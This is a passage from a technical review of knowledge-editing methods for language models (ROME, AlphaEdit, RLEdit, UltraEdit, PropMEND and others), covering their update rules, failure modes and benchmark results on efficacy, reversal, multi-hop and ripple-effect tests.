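The difference hardly matters when $k_o$ is close to $k_*$, but otherwise the denominator can come close to zero. With the covariance from the earlier worked example, $C = \mathrm{diag}(4,1)$, and $k_* = (1,1)$, the correct denominator is 1.25. If the bare key is $(4, -0.96)$, the code's denominator is $0.25 \times 4 - 0.96 = 0.04$, and the row of the update becomes 31 times as large. The bare prompt still produces the intended value, because multiplying $\Delta_{code}$ by $k_o$ gives $v_* - Wk_o$. The edit therefore appears to succeed, but an ordinary mention of the subject,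 after other text, receives 31 times the intended change.

This explains how an update could become so large, but not why it happened only with certain facts. In *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) found that on GPT-2 XL the denominator averaged 0.04 for edits that broke the model and 9.60 for others. In nearly all the harmful cases on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the subject was a single token at the start of the prompt, as "Motion" and "Twitter" appear to be. The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, and its internal vectors in these models look quite different from those of later tokens. Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral avoid this failure because their tokenizers insert a marker before the text, so the subject never comes first. When Yang and colleagues removed the marker, these models collapsed too. They did not explain why 21 other CounterFact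 edits, all with subjects ending in a full stop, broke Llama 2.

Using the averaged key throughout prevents the collapse. The table shows *Rebuilding ROME*'s results for GPT-J on 5,000 CounterFact edits, first with a fresh model for each edit and then with all the edits in sequence.

| GPT-J, 5,000 edits | Edit prompt | Rewordings | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code, separately | 99.9% | 96.3% | 75.8% |
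| Original code, in sequence | 62.4% | 59.1% | 52.1% |
| Corrected code, separately | 99.7% | 99.1% | 80.6% |
| Corrected code, in sequence | 97.9% | 96.2% | 59.5% |

So the disabling edits came from faulty code, not from a fundamental limitation of ROME, and the same code may partly explain ROME's near-chance scores after 10,000 edits in the MEMIT paper. The slower damage remains even with the corrected code. A sequence of edits still lowered the score on neighbouring facts by 21 points, and the updates continued to grow.

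However, after the correction, edits to the subjects that caused the trouble often fail on bare prompts. A bare prompt still produces the unusual first-token key, which no longer matches the key that ROME edits. When Yang and colleagues tested these edits on GPT-2 XL, only 5.2% worked with bare prompts. Placing random text before the prompt raised this to 100%, but only 16.9% of the rewordings worked.

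### AlphaEdit's protected directions

MEMIT balances the success of an edit against the damage to stored keys. AlphaEdit (Fang et al., 2025) tries to prevent this damage by restricting which key directions an update can respond to.

AlphaEdit starts from the stored keys $K_0$, estimated from ordinary text, and finds the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^\top$. An eigenvector with an eigenvalue near zero is a direction in which the stored keys have almost no component. With these eigenvectors as the columns of $U$, the matrix $P = UU^\top$ projects any vector onto the unused directions, so $PK_0 \approx 0$. A weight change of the form $\Delta P$ then leaves the stored outputs almost exactly where they were:

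$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0 + \Delta PK_0 \approx WK_0.$$

Let $K_1$ hold the new keys, $R$ their residuals, and $K_p$ the keys of all earlier edits. AlphaEdit minimises

$$\|\Delta P K_1 - R\|^2 + \|\Delta P K_p\|^2 + \|\Delta P\|^2,$$

where the second term protects earlier edits and the third limits the size of the update. Setting the derivative to zero gives the update rule

$$\Delta P = R K_1^\top P\,\big(K_pK_p^\top P + K_1K_1^\top P + I\big)^{-1}.$$

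Suppose, for example, that keys have three entries and that the third is zero in every stored key. Then $P = \mathrm{diag}(0,0,1)$, and a stored key such as $(5,2,0)$ receives none of the change. For the first edit, the formula gives the new key a fraction $\|Pk\|^2/(1+\|Pk\|^2)$ of its residual, which is 50% for a key of $(1,1,1)$ and 90% for a key of $(1,1,3)$. The protection depends on which keys were sampled. If a neighbouring subject has the key $(1,1,0.9)$ but was missing from the sample, an edit to $(1,1,1)$ gives it 45% of the residual, nearly as much as the 50% that the edited subject receives.

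The unused directions can also run out, since each edit uses up some of them. Like MEMIT, AlphaEdit changes several layers, so edits to the lower layers gradually make $P$ and the recorded keys inaccurate for the higher ones.

In Li and colleagues' test with 400 batches of 20 zsRE edits, AlphaEdit reached 86.8% efficacy on Llama 3 8B and 81.2% on Gemma 2 9B, but zero on Mistral 7B. *HiEdit* reports a harder test in which each of 8,000 edits was a separate weight change, and AlphaEdit's efficacy on Llama 3 8B fell to 16.2%. The number of updates may therefore matter more than the number of facts. Different researchers ran the two tests, so other settings could explain some of the drop, but RLEdit's score fell only from 89.4% to 81.4%.

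### RLEdit's training on whole sequences

RLEdit, Li and colleagues' own method, keeps a MEND-style editor network but trains it on models that already contain edits. Each training sequence starts from the base model and proceeds as follows:

1. The current model, with weights $W_{t-1}$, supplies the gradient for the next practice edit.
2. The editor network $H_\theta$ turns that gradient into a weight change $\Delta_t = H_\theta(\nabla_{W_{t-1}})$.
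3. The weights become $W_t = W_{t-1} + \Delta_t$, and a reward measures how well the new model handles the current fact and the last $k$ facts.
4. After the last edit in the sequence, backpropagation adjusts the editor to increase the total reward.

For fact $i$, with rewording $x'_i$, answer $y'_i$ and unrelated prompt $x_{loc,i}$, the loss after step $t$ is

$$\ell_i(W_t) = -\log p_{W_t}(y'_i \mid x'_i) + \lambda_{loc}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{W_0}(\cdot \mid x_{loc,i})\,\|\,p_{W_t}(\cdot \mid x_{loc,i})\big).$$

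The reward and the quantity that training maximises are

$$r_t = -\sum_{i=t-k}^{t}\mu^{\,t-i}\,\ell_i(W_t) - \eta\,\|\Delta_t\|^2, \qquad J = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t.$$

The factor $\mu$ gives older facts less weight, $\eta$ penalises large updates, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of later steps. Both of MEND's original losses remain, but the editor now also receives less reward when it overwrites a recent edit. The KL term always compares the current model with the original, so slow drift increases the loss even if the change at each step seems harmless.

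Li and colleagues describe this as reinforcement learning, with the editor as the agent and the weight change as its action. In practice, the method is close to MEND's outer step extended over a sequence of edits. The losses are differentiable, so backpropagation can train the editor without the trial and error usually involved in reinforcement learning.

After the 8,000 zsRE edits, RLEdit's efficacy was 89.4% on Llama 3 8B, 84.4% on Gemma 2 9B and 71.1% on Mistral 7B. Each edit took about 0.22 seconds, including the editor's training, compared with about 6 seconds for AlphaEdit. In 2,000-edit tests, training MEND and MALMEN the same way also improved their scores, by an average of about 23% for MEND and 52% for MALMEN. Retraining the same editors before every edit had helped much less, so the change in their training objective probably matters more than keeping them up to date.

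### Choosing layers for each edit

RLEdit changes the same set of layers for every fact. HiEdit adds a second network that reads the gradients, scores each layer, and selects a fixed number of them for the edit. To train this network, its developers reward it by the difference between two outcomes:

$$r_{high} = r(\text{selected layers}) - r(\text{all layers}).$$

The network therefore gains only when a partial edit works better than a full one. *HiEdit* tested this with 8,000 zsRE edits to Llama 3 8B, made one at a time. Retention in the table is the average of efficacy and generality on the first 500 edits, measured after all 8,000.

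| Llama 3 8B | Efficacy | Generality | Locality | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLEdit, all layers | 81.4% | 79.5% | 42.7% | 70.7% |
| Random layers, in training and editing | 80.1% | 78.3% | 33.6% | 68.0% |
| HiEdit | 82.1% | 80.0% | 48.4% | 75.2% |

The choice of layers hardly affects whether new edits succeed, but it affects the rest of the model. Editing randomly selected layers does worse than editing every layer, so the benefit can't come only from changing fewer weights. On Gemma 2 9B, HiEdit's advantage over RLEdit was larger, at 13 points on efficacy and 11 on retention.

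This is weaker evidence that different facts are stored in different layers, the idea behind the method. HiEdit selected layer 13 for more than 88% of the facts, so much of what it learned may be which layers are generally safe to edit. CounterFact also remains difficult. Making 8,000 edits to Llama 3 8B with HiEdit lowered the model's score on neighbouring prompts from 89.8% to 45.7%. On a stricter version of the test, which required the new answer to be the model's top prediction, only 31.7% of the edits succeeded.

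### UltraEdit's update without a trained network

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *UltraEdit*, dropped the trained editor. Their method takes the same two vectors as MEND, the layer's input $u_j$ and output gradient $\delta_j$, at the position of the answer. It joins them into one vector $z_j = (u_j, \delta_j)$ and normalises each entry with a running mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

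$$(\tilde u_j, \tilde\delta_j) = \frac{z_j - m}{\sigma + \varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The wanted change for each edit is

$$d_j = -\eta\,\|\tilde u_j\|^2\,\tilde\delta_j,$$

with $\eta$ as a step size. Put the unnormalised inputs $u_j$ in the columns of $K$ and the wanted changes in the columns of $D$. The update for the batch is then

$$\Delta W = D K^\top (K K^\top + I)^{-1}.$$

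This is MALMEN's least-squares formula with the penalty fixed at 1.

MEND already normalised its inputs, using statistics from its training set. UltraEdit instead updates the statistics with every batch. If $N$ earlier edits have mean $m$ and a sum of squared deviations $S$, a new batch of $n$ edits with mean $\bar z$ changes them to

$$m' = m + \frac{n}{N+n}(\bar z - m), \qquad S' = S + n\,\mathrm{Var}(z) + \frac{Nn}{N+n}(\bar z - m)^2,$$

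and the new variance is $S'/(N+n-1)$. For instance, suppose that one entry of the gradient had a mean of 2 and a variance of 1 over 100 edits, and that 100 new edits have a mean of 4 and the same variance. The running mean becomes 3 and the standard deviation rises from 1 to about 1.4. The method doesn't have to store the earlier edits.

Gu and colleagues claim that UltraEdit can handle two million edits. To test this, they built a dataset by having a language model write questions about Wikidata facts, and checked a random sample for quality. After two million edits in batches of 100, efficacy was between 80.7% and 83.5% on four models of 6 to 8 billion parameters. A later comparison measured 0.07 seconds per edit, and at that rate two million edits would take about 39 hours.

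The result is good evidence that new answers survive a very long sequence of edits of the same kind, but much weaker evidence about the model's other abilities. Gu and colleagues ran general benchmarks only up to 20,000 edits, after which UltraEdit had left Llama 3's scores almost unchanged, and they acknowledge that they did not run them after two million. On WikiBigEdit, another dataset of factual updates, Llama 3's efficacy fell from 79.6% after 17,000 edits to 69.0% after 500,000.

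### Why running normalisation helps

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, point out that RLEdit and UltraEdit both use running normalisation, and they offer an explanation of why it works. They split the gradient for an edit into an average $\mu$, common to all edits at that stage, and a part $\zeta_j$ specific to the edit. Let $m$ now be the running estimate of $\mu$, and $\hat\Sigma$ the running estimate of the gradients' covariance. After normalisation, the gradient is

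$$\tilde\delta_j = \hat\Sigma^{-1/2}\big(\zeta_j + (\mu - m)\big).$$

As the estimate of the mean improves, the common part disappears.

This matters because a common part adds up much faster than unrelated parts do. Suppose each of 10,000 updates has a common part of length 1 and a specific part of length 10, and the specific parts point in unrelated directions. The common parts add up to a length of 10,000, but the specific parts reach only about $10 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 1{,}000$, so the common part dominates the total change to the weights. Subtracting the mean removes the common part, and dividing by the spread prevents a few unusually large gradients from producing huge updates.

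Ma and colleagues argue that this process sustains itself because moderate updates change the gradients slowly, which keeps the running statistics accurate and the next updates moderate. Their proof assumes that the gradient distribution changes less and less over time, which they can check only indirectly. Even under that assumption, their bound on the error in the covariance levels off at a constant instead of falling to zero. The theory therefore describes how a stable sequence of edits stays stable, but it doesn't guarantee that every sequence will be stable.

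Their measurements fit the explanation. With running normalisation, consecutive updates to GPT-J were nearly at right angles to each other, and the updates to Llama 3 stayed bounded while AlphaEdit's steadily grew. Edits in the second half of a sequence also worked better when the first half had been applied than when it had been left out, and by then the running statistics were based on more data.

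Gu and colleagues give a different explanation. They say that normalisation turns the covariance of the stored keys into the identity matrix, so the $I$ in UltraEdit's formula serves the same purpose as MEMIT's $C_0$. But the algorithm as they describe it doesn't meet this condition, because the least-squares step uses the unnormalised inputs. Even with normalised inputs, scaling each entry separately would not remove the correlations between entries.

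Removing normalisation lowered UltraEdit's average efficacy on zsRE from 84.5% to 36.15%, which Gu and colleagues treat as a drastic drop. But the three unedited models in Ma and colleagues' zsRE table also average 36.15%, so the edits apparently did nothing, probably because the raw gradients were far too small for a step size chosen for normalised ones. A fair test would retune the step size. Freezing the statistics is more informative because it damaged the model, reducing efficacy to 1.1% and accuracy on unrelated questions to 0.07%.

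Ma and colleagues built StableEdit by making two changes to UltraEdit. StableEdit first makes warm-up edits to collect statistics, and it uses the full covariance matrix instead of scaling each entry separately. On Mistral 7B with WikiBigEdit, removing the warm-up lowered efficacy from 78.9% to 77.0%, and removing the full covariance lowered it to 75.1%. Warming up with medical facts instead of facts like those in the test made little difference.

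### Twenty thousand edits under one protocol

Ma and colleagues also compared the methods directly. The table gives their results after 20,000 zsRE edits in 200 batches of 100.

| Method | Mistral 7B: efficacy | Mistral 7B: locality | Llama 3 8B: efficacy | Llama 3 8B: locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 44.46% | 48.08% | 36.76% | 38.93% |
| Fine-tuning | 13.69% | 19.87% | 18.51% | 5.01% |
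| MEND | 3.33% | 0.20% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| MALMEN | 1.15% | 0.02% | 3.86% | 0.26% |
| MEMIT | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.14% | 1.40% |
| AlphaEdit | 0.00% | 0.00% | 86.10% | 26.26% |
| RLEdit | 71.62% | 30.70% | 91.09% | 41.43% |
| UltraEdit | 85.30% | 47.38% | 90.07% | 49.51% |
| StableEdit | 87.39% | 50.26% | 90.61% | 48.23% |

The unedited Mistral already gave 44.46% of the new answers, so any lower score means the edits made it worse at giving them. After editing with MEND, MALMEN, MEMIT or AlphaEdit, Mistral could answer almost no questions, whether or not they concerned edited facts. AlphaEdit succeeded on Llama 3, so testing a method on only one model can be misleading.

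Locality here means accuracy on unrelated questions, and some of the edited models score higher than the unedited ones. A model may learn the style of the test from thousands of edits written as short questions and answers, so these scores don't show that its other answers stayed the same.

### Whether the trained network was necessary

UltraEdit is nearly an untrained MALMEN editor. MALMEN inherits MEND's network, which starts by returning its input almost unchanged, and removing that network leaves normalisation followed by least squares. UltraEdit's other main change is to scale each edit by $\|\tilde u_j\|^2$ where MALMEN uses $\tilde u_j^\top u_j$. When Gu and colleagues restored a product like MALMEN's, average efficacy fell from 84.5% to 74.3%, still far above what the trained MALMEN achieved in Ma and colleagues' comparison. Ma and colleagues count MALMEN among the editors with running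 normalisation, so normalisation alone was not enough to make it perform well. A network trained on single batches appears to be worse than no network for long sequences of edits.

RLEdit is a stronger test because its network trains on sequences of edits. Ma and colleagues compared it with UltraEdit on three models and four datasets. UltraEdit had higher efficacy in all 12 cases except zsRE on Llama 3, and higher locality in 11 of the 12. It also needs no practice edits and takes about a third as long per edit as RLEdit. On this evidence, UltraEdit is the more sensible first choice for a long series of simple factual corrections.

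But the comparison does not isolate the effect of the network, because the two methods may also differ in their step sizes, penalties and other settings. RLEdit's results also vary widely between papers. For 20,000 FEVER edits to GPT-J, Gu and colleagues report an efficacy of 14.26% for RLEdit, while Ma and colleagues report 97.29%. UltraEdit scored 97.45% in both papers, so it leads RLEdit by about 83 points in the first and 0.16 points in the second.

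A direct test would run RLEdit twice, once with its network trained over sequences and once with the network left untrained at its starting point, where it returns its input. Both versions would use the same layers, token positions, running statistics and least-squares penalty, but the step size would be tuned separately for each. Several random seeds would show whether gaps of a few points are real. The test should include kinds of edit missing from the network's training, because a method without training ought to have the advantage there.

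It should also include CounterFact's neighbouring prompts, because the main reason to train an editor is that it could learn which similar inputs to leave alone, and UltraEdit has no direct way to learn this. Neither Gu and colleagues nor Ma and colleagues include CounterFact in their main comparisons. *HiEdit* uses CounterFact but leaves out UltraEdit.

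## Checking whether the model uses the new fact

The comparisons so far mostly measure whether an edited model gives the new answer when asked directly. Users will also ask questions that depend on the fact without stating it. Suppose an edit changes Justin Trudeau's country of citizenship from Canada to New Zealand. The table lists six checks of this edit, from easiest to hardest.

| Check | Example | Answer after a successful edit |
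|---|---|---|
| The edit prompt | "Justin Trudeau is a citizen of" | New Zealand |
| A rewording | "Which country's citizenship does Justin Trudeau hold?" | New Zealand |
| Free generation | The same questions, but the model writes and ends its own answer | New Zealand, with nothing false after it |
| The reversed question | "Which former prime minister of Canada is a citizen of New Zealand?" | Justin Trudeau |
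| A question that needs the fact as one step | "What is the capital of the country of which Justin Trudeau is a citizen?" | Wellington |
| Facts that should change with it | "Are Justin Trudeau and the film director Peter Jackson compatriots?" | Yes |

### Scores that give away the answer

Many editing tests use teacher forcing, a lenient scoring method that can make a failed edit look partly successful. The test checks each token of the answer after supplying the correct tokens before it. Suppose an edit should make the model answer "New Zealand", which is two tokens long, but the model still answers "Canada". It gets the first token wrong, but the test then supplies "New", and almost any model will continue with "Zealand", so the failed edit scores 50%.

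Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, identified four such aids in common use. Besides teacher forcing, tests present the question without instructions, cut the output off at the length of the correct answer, and give partial credit for each matching token. In their own evaluation, the researchers put a task instruction before the question and let the model continue from its own tokens until it produced a stop signal, such as a full stop or a line break. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, then judged the whole answer right or wrong.

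The new test set QAEdit has 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering datasets. Each model was tested only on questions it had answered wrongly before editing, so the edits corrected real errors. Each edit started from an unedited copy of the model. The tests used the corrected version of ROME's code. MEND did not run on Llama 3 because of an incompatibility.

| QAEdit, single edits | Edit prompt: with aids | Edit prompt: without | Rewording: with aids | Rewording: without |
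|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat, fine-tuning | 100.0% | 61.1% | 96.6% | 56.0% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, MEND | 94.2% | 33.3% | 90.0% | 32.8% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, ROME | 95.5% | 58.5% | 74.4% | 41.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, MEMIT | 92.9% | 55.2% | 79.1% | 45.0% |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuning | 100.0% | 56.2% | 86.2% | 50.3% |
| Mistral 7B, MEND | 90.3% | 54.4% | 89.5% | 51.6% |
| Mistral 7B, ROME | 84.5% | 55.5% | 73.5% | 43.5% |
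| Mistral 7B, MEMIT | 85.0% | 56.3% | 78.8% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuning | 100.0% | 56.0% | 98.8% | 57.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, ROME | 98.7% | 69.1% | 86.5% | 57.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, MEMIT | 96.7% | 64.9% | 88.6% | 56.6% |

Without the aids, success on the edit prompt fell by 29 to 61 percentage points. Scores on zsRE and CounterFact also fell sharply, so the new questions were not the main reason for the drop.

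The paper's best-known figure is the drop in the average score of six editors on Llama 2, from about 96% to 38.5%. Two of the six, GRACE and WISE, store their edits in added modules and leave the original weights unchanged, and both scored below 22% on QAEdit. The editors in the table average about 56% across the three models, still far below their scores on the usual tests.

MEND succeeds almost as often on rewordings as on the edit prompt itself. On Llama 2, its success rate on rewordings was 98% of its rate on edit prompts, compared with 70% for ROME. MEND also did best on rewordings in the older zsRE results, and its training rewards this. But this strength is of limited use because only a third of MEND's edits work in the first place.

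### Which aid matters most

Yang and colleagues then varied each aid separately, using Llama 3 and 3,000 QAEdit questions. Their results form a single sequence, with one more aid removed in each row.

| Change to the scoring | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four aids | 100.0% | 98.5% | 96.5% |
| Add a task instruction | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% |
| Stop supplying the correct earlier tokens | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% |
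| Stop giving partial credit | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% |
| Let the model end its own answer | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% |

The last row should match the main experiment, where ROME scored 69.1% on Llama 3, but the two differ by 13 points. Randomly sampling 3,000 questions would not produce a gap that large, so the sequence is more reliable for comparing the sizes of the effects than for exact success rates.

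The largest drop comes from letting the model decide when to stop. When asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then kept repeating the name. Another, asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, correctly began with "April 1st" but added that it ended at noon on April 2nd. The second answer would mislead a reader, but a reader would probably still get the right name from the first, so some of the drop reflects clumsy writing rather than a missing fact.

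An edit that passes without the aids has at least produced a usable answer, but it may have changed little else, since even a cache that altered no weights could pass almost all of the ordinary zsRE test. The passing rates above are also for single edits. After 1,000 edits made one at a time, MEND, ROME and MEMIT all scored 0.2% or less on QAEdit without the aids.

### The reversed question

Language models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often can't answer questions that start from B, a failure researchers call the reversal curse. An edited model that passes the reversed check can answer "Trudeau" when asked about New Zealand, as well as "New Zealand" when asked about Trudeau.

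Facts about citizenship are awkward to check this way because a country has millions of citizens. The question needs an extra description to identify one person, such as "former prime minister of Canada", and a model might answer "Trudeau" from the description alone. Testers should also ask the unedited model the same question and count only the improvement.

*Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* (2023) introduced BAKE, a benchmark for reversed facts, and found serious failures in most existing editors. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) still describes the problem as common to all editing algorithms, and looks for a remedy in the model's internal representation of relations rather than in the editor.

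This failure is expected from both families. ROME and MEMIT tie an edit to the subject's name, so it works in only one direction, as with the Space Needle. MEND doesn't tie edits to the name, but the rewordings it trains on normally ask for the same answer as the edit prompt, so they usually don't teach it to answer the reverse question.

Word order makes the problem worse in models that generate text from left to right, since they learn to predict later words from earlier ones. According to *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), masked diffusion models such as LLaDA, which aren't limited to that order, only partly avoid the problem. Such a model can represent the reversed question, but an edit fitted to one key may still have no effect on the answer. The paper's method, Multi-View Edit, computes a key from each side of the statement and edits both. An editor could do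 something similar for Trudeau by making a second edit under a key for New Zealand, but a country with many notable citizens would need many such edits.

### The new fact as one step

Someone who learns that Trudeau is a New Zealander and already knows the capital of New Zealand can combine the two. Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQuAKE*, tested whether edited models can do the same. Each of their questions follows a chain of two to four facts, in which the object of one fact is the subject of the next:

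$$(\text{Justin Trudeau},\ \text{citizenship},\ \text{New Zealand}),\quad (\text{New Zealand},\ \text{capital},\ \text{Wellington}).$$

An edit changes one or more links in a chain, and the test includes only chains whose final answer changes as a result. For the Trudeau edit, this rule excludes a question about the head of state, because Canada and New Zealand share one and the same answer would be correct before and after the edit.

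MQuAKE has 9,218 chains of facts with invented edits and 1,868 with real changes between 2021 and 2023, such as a new prime minister. One invented case makes James Watt the creator of the film *WALL-E* and moves the University of Glasgow to Beijing. The model must work out that the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator now has its headquarters in Beijing, not Emeryville, California. Zhong and colleagues kept only chains whose original facts GPT-J could recall one by one, so failures should not result from missing background knowledge. Their main experiment used 3,000 of the chains with invented edits.

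| GPT-J on MQuAKE, 2023 | Edited facts recalled | All facts in the chain recalled | Chain question answered | Answered with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | – | 100.0% | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 46.9% | 26.5% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| MEND | 73.2% | 60.4% | 8.0% | 11.7% |
| ROME | 88.3% | 84.6% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 91.3% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

The unedited model answered only 40.5% of the chain questions, although it could recall every fact in them, so 40.5% is a fairer ceiling than 100%. After editing with MEMIT, the model could recall the facts in 91.3% of the chains. If edited facts were as usable as the original ones, it would have answered about 37% of the chain questions (40.5% of 91.3%), but it answered only 7.0%.

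The scoring was also generous, because each chain comes with three wordings of its question and a model needed to answer only one correctly. A model with an independent 10% chance of answering each wording correctly would score about 27%. *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025), which compares its own method with ROME and MEMIT on MQuAKE, therefore reports accuracy per question as well as per case. *PokeMQA* (2023) adds a stricter score that counts an answer only if every intermediate answer is also correct, which excludes lucky guesses.

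Written reasoning helped ROME far more than MEND, possibly because the edited fact is often a later link in the chain. "Of which country is Pierre Trudeau's eldest son a citizen?" doesn't contain Justin Trudeau's name, so ROME's key appears only once the model has written the name down as an intermediate step. *MQuAKE* doesn't test this explanation directly. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) can, because it separates 240 two-step questions in which the edited fact comes first from 359 in which it comes second. It also scores the edited step, the unedited step and the whole question separately, which makes it possible to check whether a failed edit or damage elsewhere explains a low score on the whole question.

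Anyone comparing MQuAKE results across years should also check which version of the data each result uses. In September 2024 Zhong and colleagues corrected the 3,000-chain subset because some of its edits contradicted each other. The correction should matter most for tests that insert the edits for many chains at once.

### Facts that should change with it

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, define the ripple effect of an edit as all the facts that the model must add, change or delete to match the world after the edit. Moving Rome to France, for example, would change the country of the Colosseum, the language spoken in the city and much else. Because this set of facts can be enormous, they tested only facts within two steps of the edit, using about 5,000 edits and six kinds of question. The edits covered recent facts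 that were probably absent from the models' training data, random subjects, and subjects with heavily visited Wikipedia pages.

In a study of five language models, three editing methods usually changed the fact itself but failed most of the ripple tests. Larger models did better on these tests, and edits to well-known subjects led to more logical errors. Stating the new fact in the prompt instead of editing the model gave the best results.

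*PropMEND* repeated the test in 2025 on Llama 3.2 1B, a newer but very small model that had first been given some training to give short answers. The table shows the percentage of answers that GPT-4o-mini judged correct. The examples apply each kind of question to the Trudeau edit.

| Kind of question | Example | Before editing | MEMIT | MEND | Fact in the prompt | PropMEND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
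| Logical generalisation | Is Peter Jackson a compatriot of Trudeau? | 13.5 | 13.8 | 11.7 | 31.9 | 25.0 |
| Compositionality I | The capital of Trudeau's country | 11.0 | 14.6 | 10.2 | 24.9 | 27.7 |
| Compositionality II | The citizenship of Pierre Trudeau's eldest son | 9.3 | 11.6 | 69.8 | 22.6 | 85.7 |
| Subject aliasing | The citizenship of Justin Pierre James Trudeau | 8.2 | 16.2 | 80.8 | 39.2 | 82.1 |
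| Preservation | His Canadian citizenship, if the edit only adds a second one | 10.4 | 7.9 | 8.4 | 13.6 | 27.3 |
| Relation specificity | The name of his mother | 29.0 | 26.3 | 25.8 | 30.0 | 35.6 |

MEND scored high on two kinds of question, but the answer to both is always the new object, here "New Zealand". An edit that made the model say "New Zealand" a little too readily would pass both. Across all the test questions, 31.9% have an answer that appears word for word in the edit. On propagation questions whose answers do *not* appear there, the unedited model scored 9.2%, MEND 8.2% and MEMIT 12.7%. Stating the fact in the prompt gave 22.4%. So by 2025 neither family had made much progress on this test, at least on a model of this size.

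Even 22.4% is low, partly because many questions concern obscure people. If an edit makes a politician the new prime minister, a model that doesn't know the politician's siblings can't name the prime minister's siblings, however well the edit worked. The original scoring rule was also flawed because it searched for the correct answer in the question and the model's reply together, so a question that contained the answer counted as a pass.

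Some consequences may follow an edit more easily than others because of how the weights change. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss on the edited fact and $g'$ the gradient of the loss $L'$ on a related fact. After a small fine-tuning step of size $\alpha$ on the edited fact,

$$\Delta L' \approx -\alpha\, g^\top g'.$$

Storing a new fact makes a related answer more likely only if the gradients for the two facts point in broadly the same direction. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) measures this similarity and relates it to how well ripple effects succeed. If "Trudeau is a citizen of New Zealand" and "the capital of Trudeau's country is Wellington" use different parts of the network, their gradients will be nearly at right angles, and storing the first will do little to make the second more likely.

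### Training an editor on consequences

To address this, PropMEND trains the editor to produce such consequences. It keeps MEND's network and locality loss but changes the text used to compute the gradient and the questions used to train the editor.

MEND computes its gradient from the answer tokens alone. PropMEND takes the whole statement of the new fact, $f$, and uses the ordinary language-modelling loss on every token:

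$$L_{in} = -\log p_\theta(f).$$

In the training loss, PropMEND replaces MEND's rewording with $P$ questions $q_i$ that follow from the fact, with answers $a_i$:

$$L_e = -\frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\log p_{\tilde\theta}(a_i \mid q_i).$$

For the Trudeau edit, the statement would be "Justin Trudeau is a citizen of New Zealand", and a training question might ask for the capital or currency of his country. The editor needs these questions only during training and receives only the statement when it makes an edit. PropMEND also edits more layers than MEND, including lower ones.

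A second dataset is designed to separate failures of propagation from missing knowledge, using entities that are well covered by small models' existing knowledge. Each example describes an invented person or company and connects it to three real entities. In one example, Adam Jacobson was born in the United States, spent most of his adult life in South Korea and retired to China. The model is then asked for the capital of the country where he spent most of his adult life, which is Seoul. The model must already contain the fact that Seoul is the capital of South Korea, but it can get the facts about Jacobson only from the edit.

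The training set has 4,000 such examples. Separate tests use real entities that are missing from the training set, kinds of question that are missing from it, or both. For instance, an editor trained on questions about capitals and currencies might be tested on a question about a country's largest religion.

| Accuracy on questions that follow from the fact | Both familiar | New entities | New relations | Both new |
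|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B before editing | 8.3% | 7.1% | 8.9% | 10.9% |
| MEND | 14.7% | 14.2% | 10.1% | 10.7% |
| MEMIT | 12.8% | 14.4% | 12.0% | 13.8% |
| Fact in the prompt | 38.1% | 41.5% | 29.4% | 31.7% |
| PropMEND | 76.7% | 35.2% | 34.5% | 18.3% |
| PropMEND, larger editor and more training data | 97.8% | 42.5% | 41.8% | 20.9% |

With familiar entities and relations, PropMEND was twice as accurate as the model with the fact in its prompt. Most of PropMEND's accuracy came from its training questions. In a version that edits fewer layers, replacing those questions with rewordings of the fact cut accuracy from 60.8% to 12.4%, about the same as MEND. MEND's lack of propagation is therefore largely due to what it trains on, and the form of its weight changes doesn't rule propagation out.

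When both the entities and the relations were new, accuracy fell to 18.3%, below the 31.7% for the prompt. A larger version, with 30,000 training examples and an editor of 2.8 billion parameters (more than the model it was editing), was close to perfect on the familiar questions but gained less than three points on the hardest ones.

This pattern may mean that the editor, rather than the edited model, is doing the reasoning. An editor trained many times on South Korea could learn that the capital is Seoul and write "Seoul" into the edit along with "South Korea", leaving the edited model nothing to work out. Such an editor would improve with size and do very well on familiar questions, but fail on new ones. The earlier ripple results also suggest this. PropMEND raised accuracy on relation specificity from 29.0% to 35.6%, even though the answers to those questions don't depend on the edit,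 so its weight changes must carry more than the new fact.

It is probably not the whole explanation. The editor was not trained on the new entities, yet accuracy on questions about them rose from 7.1% to 35.2%. Some of this gain may come from answers that familiar and new entities share. For example, the euro is the currency of both Germany, which was in the training set, and Italy, which was not. But an answer that belongs to only one entity, such as the capital of Hungary, would probably have to come from the base model's knowledge. PropMEND may therefore learn some ability to connect new facts to old ones, mostly through the kinds of connection it was trained on. The edits also damaged some of the model's existing knowledge about those entities. Accuracy on direct questions, such as the capital of a named country, fell from 94.3% to 81.6% with new entities, and from 90.7% to 77.5% when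 the relations were new too.

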